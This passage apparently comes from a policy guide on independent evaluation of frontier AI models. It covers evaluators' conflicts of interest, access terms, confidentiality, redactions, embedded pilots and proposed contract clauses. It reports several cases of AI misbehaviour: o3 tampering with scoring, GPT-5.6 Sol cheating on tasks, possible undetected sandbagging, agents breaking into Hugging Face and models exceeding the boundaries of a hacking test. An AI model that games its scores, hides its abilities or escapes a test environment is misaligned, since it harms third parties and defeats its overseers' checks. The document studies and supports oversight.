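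AEF-1 therefore relies mostly on disclosure, and the letter adds bans. Both documents are voluntary. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio have begun to use AEF-1.

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued in November that the Forum's members are too close to the AI industry to count as independent. People involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 in response, but he was not reassured. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published in December, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained that the standard ignores the long literature on conflicts of interest, and he listed several ties that its checklist would miss.

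### Shares and other business

An evaluator who owns the developer's shares loses money if a bad result delays a release. The usual rule is that the evaluator must sell the shares or stay off the test. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest, either directly or through a spouse or dependant, and the organisation holds no shares in AI developers. People can disagree about what counts as "significant", so this rule is harder to enforce than the one in UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists*. Under the guidance from UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, an assessor has a conflict if they own any shares in a company named in an application, or if the applicant's organisation pays them more than £5,000 a year.

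The rule should also cover relatives' interests. In a hypothetical example from Bak-Coleman, a man gives his shares in a company to his sister and then evaluates the company, and no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist reveals this. Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) applies its recusal rule to close relatives' interests too in the lab's joint projects with outside partners.

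Competitors' stakes are harder to deal with. AEF-1 forbids a model's developer from controlling the evaluator, but a rival developer could control it without breaking that rule, provided the evaluator disclosed the rival's shares. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he doesn't claim to know whether Anthropic still has the stake.

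An evaluator with ties to a competitor would probably still search hard, since the competitor gains if the test finds something alarming. The danger is that the evaluator will exaggerate the findings or leak confidential information. Bak-Coleman recommends the approach of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for doctors. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. In a capability test, someone with ties to a competitor could help build tools but have no say in which successes count or what the report concludes.

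The most awkward case of 2026 involves consulting sales. On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate Anthropic's models from the inside. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, checking whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

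Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. It agreed to train 30,000 consultants to get more businesses using Anthropic's Claude models, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no organisation has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture.

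This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter's signatories want to rule out. If Accenture's evaluators found a dangerous ability in Claude, they could delay a product that their colleagues were selling and alarm clients who had already bought it. The arrangement fits better with the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one customer, but the managers responsible for that customer might worry more about losing it.

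According to Stanciuc, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because no pooled or government funding exists yet, and it thinks either would be better. Lack of money doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Anthropic's investment of a billion dollars over five years comes to $200 million a year, about five times the cost of the hypothetical fund in the previous section, although it covers much more than capability tests.

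DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no sign that company auditors went easier on clients who also bought consulting, but those auditors had lawsuits to fear. A buyer who wants Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI could still ask it to separate evaluation from sales. The evaluators' pay and promotion shouldn't depend on sales of Claude, and nobody who works on those sales should see or comment on a draft report.

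### Past and future jobs

One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation team simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. As Bak-Coleman points out, someone who left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

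His most serious example concerns METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but that the entry for simultaneous employment was still "No". He cites METR's disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the employment question didn't require it to. Disclosing the talks was much better than not mentioning them, but taking the evaluator off the assessment would have been safer.

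He also mentions a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR lists the researcher among its technical staff, and its *Why donate?* page confirms that OpenAI took part in the assessment. Bak-Coleman found no mention of the researcher's recent job at OpenAI in the report's AEF-1 checklist. In another case, a former OpenAI consultant listed as a contributor to the company's safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered the same model. Someone in that position may be judging their own earlier work, which is a problem even if they no longer have financial ties to the company.

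Bak-Coleman gives no evidence that any of these ties changed a result, but a possible job can be a larger temptation than the shares that most policies focus on. Suppose an evaluator who earns $150,000 a year is discussing a $450,000 job with the developer. If an alarming report would lower the chance of an offer by 20 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator $60,000 in expected pay in the first year alone. Someone with $100,000 of the developer's shares would lose $5,000 if the same report lowered the share price by 5%.

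A buyer could require evaluators to disclose any work for the developer or its competitors in the past four years, and keep the developer's former employees off tests of its models for a year after they leave. A longer ban would exclude people who often know which tools and prompts work best on those models. Anyone who helped build or test the model being evaluated should stay off the team no matter how long ago they left, but can answer the team's questions.

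An evaluator who begins talking to the developer about a job should say so at once and leave the test. Requiring evaluators to wait for a period after the report before joining the developer would help too, but may be hard to enforce because California, home to several leading developers, doesn't recognise most contracts that stop people from changing employers. The buyer can instead require a second evaluator to recheck the work of anyone who joins the developer within a year, which gives evaluators less reason to go easy on a future employer.

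### Donations and free computing

Evaluators disagree about whose money they can safely take. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with some support from governments. Transluce may accept money from developers and their staff, but publishes what share of its revenue comes from them. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing directly from developers, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

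In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks the companies whose models it tests to pay a fair market price, and refuses grants or investments from them. It reasons that a healthy industry has to pay its evaluators properly. A fee for a specified job is also easier for outsiders to judge than a gift.

Donations are most likely to influence the people who run an evaluator's budget. Transluce's directors know that staff at two of the companies it may test supplied 38% of its revenue and can stop giving at any time. It is hard to tell whether this encourages tougher or more lenient evaluations. Some Anthropic employees may give precisely because they want somebody to be tough on their employer. Others may object to funding a report that delays their product, especially if much of their wealth is in the company's shares.

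Publishing the percentages shows readers the problem but doesn't help them correct for it. A cap would do more. Under IESBA's code for accountants, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years in a row faces extra review and must eventually give up the client. Many separate donors are less of a threat than one client who can cancel a contract, so an evaluator might reasonably allow up to 20% of its funding to come from the staff of any one developer. Transluce's funding from Anthropic staff would have exceeded that limit in 2025.

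It also matters which donors a rule covers. Transluce counts people as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave, so its published figure leaves out someone who left a month earlier with millions in shares. METR's donation page bans gifts from frontier company employees but doesn't mention former employees either. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. No evaluator can track every donor's investments, but it could ask about the investments of the few who supply more than, say, 5% of its income.

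METR's refusal of money also has an exception, since the companies give it "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for testing the developer's own model do little harm, because the developer has to provide access anyway and computing is usually a small part of the cost of a test. Tokens for an evaluator's other research are closer to a grant. If the evaluator's daily work depended on them, a developer could badly damage it by cutting them off. An evaluator should therefore publish the market value of its free computing and keep enough money in reserve to buy six months' worth. Transluce at least discloses free credits in the research that uses them.

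| Evaluator | Money from developers | Other support or business | Most useful extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free tokens | Publish their value and keep a reserve |
| Transluce | None directly in 2025 | 38% of 2025 revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic staff | Cap the share from any one developer's staff |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | Refuses other grants and investments from companies it tests | Let someone else choose the evaluator |
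| Accenture | Direct payment from Anthropic | Helps businesses adopt Claude | Separate the evaluators from the sales staff |

### Friends and return invitations

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this admission in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and argues that it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw altogether if the same standard applied to it.

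An evaluator with friends at the developer is unlikely to hide a successful attack, but might skip a technique because a friend says the developer has already tried it. Those friends can also tell evaluators about problems that a stranger would never hear about. The buyer should require evaluators to recuse themselves if a partner, housemate or close relative works at the developer. For other social ties, the buyer should make sure that at least one senior member of the team comes from outside the social circle, and that this person decides when the search can stop.

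Everyone in an evaluation organisation wants to be invited back, so recusal can't remove this conflict. Disclosure achieves little, since readers already know that evaluators want to see the next model. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 can't address. Only the terms on which the developer grants and withdraws access can do much to reduce this pressure. A conflict-of-interest policy can still require evaluators to report any hint from the developer that future work depends on a more favourable result.

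### Whether disclosure is enough

Most of these policies assume that an evaluator who knows about a conflict can resist its influence, or that a reader who knows about it can correct for it. Research on auditors and advisers gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. They described a process of "moral seduction", in which pressure to slant conclusions builds gradually and each small concession seems reasonable at the time. On their account, honest people need protection from conflicts as much as dishonest ones do, and threats of punishment for fraud don't help much because those compromised don't think they are doing anything wrong.

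This kind of bias could affect many decisions in elicitation. An evaluator has to judge whether a failure is spurious or real, whether another scaffold is worth a week's work, and whether a score has levelled off. Someone who would rather not find a dangerous ability could lean slightly the same way on each question and sincerely defend every answer. However, Moore and colleagues offered a theory based on psychological research and didn't measure how biased working auditors are.

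Disclosure can even make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers got advice from people who had seen the jar up close, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. The advisers may have felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate. The effect may be weaker among evaluators, since a coin-guessing game has none of the professional norms of a safety test, but it would be rash to assume that it disappears.

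Disclosure is still useful. Bak-Coleman could criticise METR and Transluce in such detail largely because of what they and their staff had made public. But disclosure should be the minimum. When a tie can't be removed, the buyer should add a check by someone who doesn't share it. For example, an outsider could relabel a random sample of the failed attempts without seeing the original labels. If the evaluator called 60% of the sample real failures and the outsider called only 35% real, the evaluator should do more work.

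METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, contains a helpful test. Staff write down the full details of any conflict and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. This covers job talks and friendships without a separate rule for each. Its weakness is that staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and unconscious bias could affect that judgement too. Asking a real outsider would be better and would take an hour or two.

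### Evaluators who may lean towards alarm

Some critics think evaluators are biased in the other direction. Many of the Forum's members have grown on funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and regards advanced AI as a serious danger to humanity. An evaluator whose donors believe this may find it easier to raise money after a frightening result than after a dull one.

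Bass (2026) makes the accusation most bluntly, in a post on X. He alleges that a foundation with a large holding of Anthropic shares funds much of the AI safety world, and that METR therefore depends on Anthropic's success as well as on public fear of AI. He also calls METR an evaluator on Anthropic's payroll, which contradicts METR's account of its funding. The foundation he names, Good Ventures, isn't among the donors METR lists. However, that list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without naming their donors.

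The two halves of his charge also imply opposite biases. Dependence on Anthropic's share price would give evaluators a reason to go easy on Anthropic's models, while dependence on frightened donors would give them a reason to be harsh. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a critic who shares the worry about human extinction, argues that the evaluators' work has ended up helping the AI companies. Nobody seems to have measured which bias is stronger, if either is. But not all of METR's findings make AI look more powerful. In a randomised trial, it found that experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

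A worried evaluator has one clear advantage in a capability test: they want to keep searching. Their bias is more likely to show later, when they judge how much success on a stand-in task reveals about real-world harm. They might say a model broke into a network on its own when a person had rescued it twice, or assume that a laboratory step is easy when it defeats most novices. A buyer can have such an evaluator run the search and ask someone with a different outlook to write the estimate of real-world risk. Both should agree in advance on what result would change their minds.

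### Questions to put to an evaluator

A buyer should ask for written answers before signing the contract and again when the report is ready, because people's ties can change during a test.

1. Which developers, or current and former staff of a developer, supplied more than 5% of your income in either of the past two years? Which of your other large donors own shares in AI companies?
2. What other business do you, or any company that owns you, do with this developer or its competitors?
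3. How much free computing did developers give you last year, and how long could you work without it?
4. Who on the team has worked or consulted for this developer or a competitor in the past four years, and did any of them work on this model?
5. Has anyone on the team discussed a job with the developer since the work began?
6. Do any team members, or their partners or close relatives, own shares in the developer or a competitor?
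7. Who on the team has a partner, relative or close friend at the developer?
8. Who decides whether someone has to leave a test, and when did that last happen?
9. What is the most unwelcome thing you have published about a developer or a donor's favourite cause, and what happened afterwards?

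## Securing access, time and the right to publish

An independent evaluator still needs the developer's permission to do almost anything. If the developer supplies the wrong version of the model, or withdraws access after a week, even a careful search can miss much of what the model can do. If the contract lets the developer veto publication, the findings may never reach anyone else. The evaluator has to negotiate these terms before seeing the model, when it doesn't yet know what the work will need.

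### Model versions and permitted methods

By default, OpenAI gives outside evaluators models it plans to release. For some hacking and biology tests, it has also supplied versions without safeguards. It has let several organisations read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. For a June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding tool. Such a guide takes the developer little effort and can save an evaluator days.

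Outsiders find it harder to get permission and equipment for fine-tuning. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it, it asked outside assessors to review the work rather than repeat it, reasoning that few organisations beyond the major AI companies had the infrastructure to repeat it. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions. But a reviewer can only recommend a technique, and the developer's staff decide whether to try it. A contract could instead let the evaluator write the instructions and supply the training data, while the developer's engineers run the job.

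Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before the public can use it. The developers who took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shared their most capable internal models. A buyer should ask for the same access, and for a short retest if the developer trains the model further before release.

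Developers have one good reason to hesitate before sharing a version without safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testers had reported incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a hacking test. The contract should therefore make someone responsible for isolating the test network, and require the evaluator to show that the isolation works before the developer hands over the model.

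### Time with the model

METR spent 15 days evaluating OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, METR tested earlier versions of both models and saw some of OpenAI's internal results. METR estimated that o3 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

Fifteen days include about 11 working days, so a team of three would have had roughly 260 hours for both models, compared with 480 hours for one model in the earlier specimen contract. Evaluators also had to spend part of their time checking successes, because o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at making a program run faster.

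According to OpenAI's summary, METR concluded that testing a finished model supports only limited assurances about safety, and that stronger assurances might require accounting for known gaps in elicitation. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that sandbagging might not be visible in outputs. OpenAI called its own results and its partners' a lower bound. After testing o1-preview in 2024, METR had also said it could not confidently put an upper bound on that model's capabilities.

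Nobody knows how much another month of testing would have raised METR's score for o3. The score, an hour and a half, was already above the trend from earlier models, so the short test didn't make o3 look unremarkable. Even so, a buyer shouldn't treat that score as the model's limit.

A developer can also reduce how much testing gets done, without changing the dates, by limiting how fast the evaluator can use the model. Ten attempts at each of 70 tasks, at up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 35 billion tokens. At 500,000 tokens a minute, that would take about 49 days of continuous running. The contract should specify the speed as well as the number of days, and the days should count only once the model works with the evaluator's tools.

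### Control over scope

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the break-in, and METR published their review. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. This omission was important because OpenAI itself said that a training run had reinforced complex cheating.

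Readers knew about that limit, but scope can also shrink after the work begins. While METR was studying how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the study by the news site Bot Mutiny.

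Developers will want some control over access, because evaluators could otherwise ask to see anything. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a reasonable compromise. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing refusals gives the developer a reason to grant access and lets readers judge whether the missing evidence matters.

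In capability tests, the evaluator also needs time and permission to investigate unexpected results. Suppose that on the last day of a hacking test, the evaluator discovers that the model is good at deceiving a company's staff. A fixed scope would force the evaluator to stop there. The contract could let the evaluator take ten extra days whenever a new ability appears, without seeking new permission.

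### What OpenAI's contracts keep confidential

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it described as illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. The wording varies, so the excerpts probably come from more than one kind of contract.

One excerpt lets evaluators use their work for non-commercial research, academic publication or teaching. They need OpenAI's advance written permission to disclose confidential information, and OpenAI must review and approve each use in writing "prior to any publication or disclosure". Read literally, the approval requirement covers a conference talk or a private warning to another developer as well as a public report.

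The definitions of confidential information are very broad.

| What is confidential | What this means for a capability test |
|---|---|
| Models, versions and snapshots that are not public on the proposed publication date, and their outputs | Results from a version without refusals can stay confidential even after the ordinary model's release |
| Anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using those models | The finding itself is confidential, and so is a null result |
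| The evaluator's work product in general | Tests of a public model may need clearance too |
| Technical and business information that the evaluator sees | The evaluator can't quote internal scores that would put its own in context |
| The terms of the agreement | The evaluator can't tell readers what it agreed not to publish |

The first row matters most for elicitation, because a developer will probably never release the version without refusals. Earlier versions of a model, such as the early versions of o3 that METR tested, may never become public either.

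Another excerpt gives evaluators more freedom. Most information stops being confidential after two years, unless it is a trade secret, and the restrictions don't apply to noncommercial research on a generally available version. Evaluators may also disclose what a law or court requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. But two years is a long wait, since a leading developer releasing a model every two months would put out about a dozen newer ones in that time.

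None of the excerpts sets a deadline for OpenAI to answer or limits its grounds for refusing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review.

METR's experience in June 2026 suggests that a developer may use its approval rights less strictly than the contract allows. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions or their tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR rightly told readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight. A veto can also affect a report without being used, because an evaluator may leave out whatever it expects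 the developer to cut.

It is still worth letting developers review reports before publication, because they can catch honest mistakes and because a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September 2026 also ask for time to fix findings before publication. A developer may well need a few weeks to strengthen its safeguards against a newly found ability. Without a time limit, though, it could delay publication for a "fix" until the model is obsolete. At the same pace of one release every two months, a report held for a 90-day review would come out a month after the model's successor.

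The details a developer might cut from a report can change how a result should be interpreted. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. The model's estimated 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. A report that gave only the first would have made the result look much more certain than the evidence allowed.

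### How Anthropic redacted METR's findings

Redaction is narrower than a veto, because the developer removes particular facts and the evaluator publishes the rest. But METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows that a developer can still remove a lot. Capability tests with deep access will face the same problem, although this study did not test one model's dangerous abilities.

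METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen people there and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

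The main public evidence of the acceleration is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone with only these numbers could reasonably think the acceleration was modest.

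METR saw more evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

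That reason is partly persuasive. A rival could learn from the details, and helping every developer move faster would conflict with the concern behind a study of whether AI development is moving dangerously fast. But the same reason could justify redacting almost anything informative about how a company builds its models, and Anthropic alone decided what to redact. A neutral expert could have checked whether each redaction protected something a competitor could use.

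METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the conclusion from the table, but they can see how far they are relying on METR's judgement. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

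Deep access also let evaluators reach conclusions that nobody could have reached from the public version of Anthropic's report alone. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

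Commentators mostly agree that a redacted report is better than none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A buyer could get some of the same benefit without a subpoena by requiring in the contract that the unredacted report go to a government institute or a second evaluator bound by the same secrecy.

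### OpenAI's embedded pilots

In September 2026, after details of the attack on Hugging Face emerged, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company during a pilot.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
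| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December; no pay |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's control | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
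| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Sets its own priorities within the run; takes no pay |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes lessons as it goes |

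These pilots mainly concern how models behave and how well OpenAI supervises them, rather than what the models can do, although METR's will include elicitation experiments. Their terms are still useful precedents.

OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing and provide devices and a place to work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work because its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers.

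Each member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a developer could use them to exclude the person best at elicitation. A buyer should require written reasons for each rejection and let the evaluator report how many people the developer turned down.

Transluce has editorial control, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether these restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has similar rights, and its terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

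The most serious restriction for anyone copying these terms is that Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. Those models often matter most in a capability test, since OpenAI's staff may use them for months before the public can. A buyer could agree to keep secret how an internal model works but still insist on the right to publish whether it crossed a named danger threshold.

#### Whether this is employee-level access

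Transluce said in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

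OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

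Von Arx is right that this falls short of what Altman promised. The lack of standards is a good reason to start small, but OpenAI knew about it in September. Mowshowitz takes a similar view but welcomes the pilots because no one forced OpenAI to run them.

An investigator who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning needs the company's messages, but in a capability test, conversations with staff are more valuable. The engineers who use a model every day know which tools and prompts work best and which attempts have failed. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and under-elicitation is often one of them. A buyer who can't get access to the company's Slack should still press for several hours with those engineers.

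### Settling disputes

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at the company, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Its members can then question executives about the evidence, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and no outsider makes the final decision.

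The rules for publishing during a dispute may matter more than who decides it. If the evaluator can't publish until both sides agree, the developer can block publication by stalling. A contract could let the evaluator publish everything except the disputed passages, with a note that a dispute is under way, while an arbitrator whom both sides approved in advance rules on those passages. The arbitrator should have enough technical knowledge to judge whether a passage reveals a trade secret or only embarrasses the developer.

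### Protecting both the weights and the questions

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions to a model through the developer's servers, the developer could see them and train the next model to answer them. If the developer instead sends its weights to the evaluator, a leak could be disastrous. OpenAI offers to retain no data from some tests, but an evaluator has to trust the company to keep that promise.

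AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, tried a technical solution with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read what is in its memory. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* explains how it worked:

1. Google and AVERI each supplied code, with trade secrets blacked out. A checking program allowed the hidden passages to use only listed operations, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could therefore approve code it couldn't read, knowing that the code had no way to send its questions out.
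2. Both sides approved the code, and the hardware produced a certificate that the enclave was running what they had approved.
3. The encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted questions went into the enclave, where the model answered the questions.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report.

The questions came from an unused reserve set in AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI took no payment. The pilot showed that the method could work, but not how safe the model was, because neither side published a score.

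The protection was also incomplete. Some of Google's code was too hard to adapt, so AVERI had to accept parts that nobody could inspect or restrict as planned. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because Google's own services signed the certificate. The computing overhead should be under 5%, but legal work and code review took far more time and money.

Enclaves suit a fixed list of questions much better than a search for a model's best performance. An evaluator improving a scaffold may rewrite it several times a day and can't wait for both sides to approve each version. The pilot's model was also small enough to run on a single chip. For now, a buyer could use an enclave for the final test tasks, which most need to stay secret, and let the evaluator do the practice work through an ordinary connection.

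### Clauses worth asking for

Developers who signed the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* have already agreed to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The clauses below suggest specific numbers for "adequate" as starting points for negotiation, and also cover publication. A buyer who can't get everything should give priority to the right to describe what the developer withheld, because without it readers can't tell a thorough test from a heavily restricted one.

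| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| The developer supplies the most capable version in internal use, without refusals and with its raw reasoning. | A weaker or more cautious version gives a low score that reveals little about what a thief or the company's own staff could do. |
| The evaluator may use any prompt, tool or scaffold. The developer either allows fine-tuning or runs it to the evaluator's instructions. | Reviewing the developer's methods can't show what an untried method would have achieved. |
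| The test lasts at least 30 working days from the first successful run, at a speed that allows the evaluator to spend the whole token budget. The developer makes up any lost days. | Technical delays and usage limits otherwise come out of the time for elicitation. |
| The evaluator gets at least five hours with engineers who know how to get the best from the model. | They can point out techniques that an outsider would miss. |
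| The developer sets any limits on scope before the work starts. The evaluator may publish later changes and refused requests. | The developer can't quietly drop a question once the answer looks unwelcome. |
| The evaluator's conclusions, its own methods and the terms of the contract are not confidential. | Broad definitions can turn the finding itself into the developer's secret. |
| The developer has 15 working days to suggest corrections and redactions. Silence counts as approval. | A report is most useful while people are still deciding how to use and guard the model. |
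| The developer may redact only trade secrets, personal data, and details that would help someone cause harm. It gives a reason for each redaction. | A developer can't remove a result because it is embarrassing, but dangerous instructions stay private. |
| The evaluator may describe what is missing and how far its conclusions depend on it. A named government institute receives the full report. | Readers learn how much they have to take on trust, and someone outside the company can check the evidence. |
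| An independent arbitrator settles disputes within ten working days. The evaluator may publish everything else meanwhile. | The developer gains nothing by prolonging an argument. |
| The evaluator may warn the relevant authorities at once about a serious and urgent danger. | A duty to wait for written approval could delay a warning until it is too late. |
| The developer may not end the test or refuse access to its next model because of a finding. | Without this promise, an evaluator may use its other rights too timidly. |

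## Checking whether the evaluator tried hard enough

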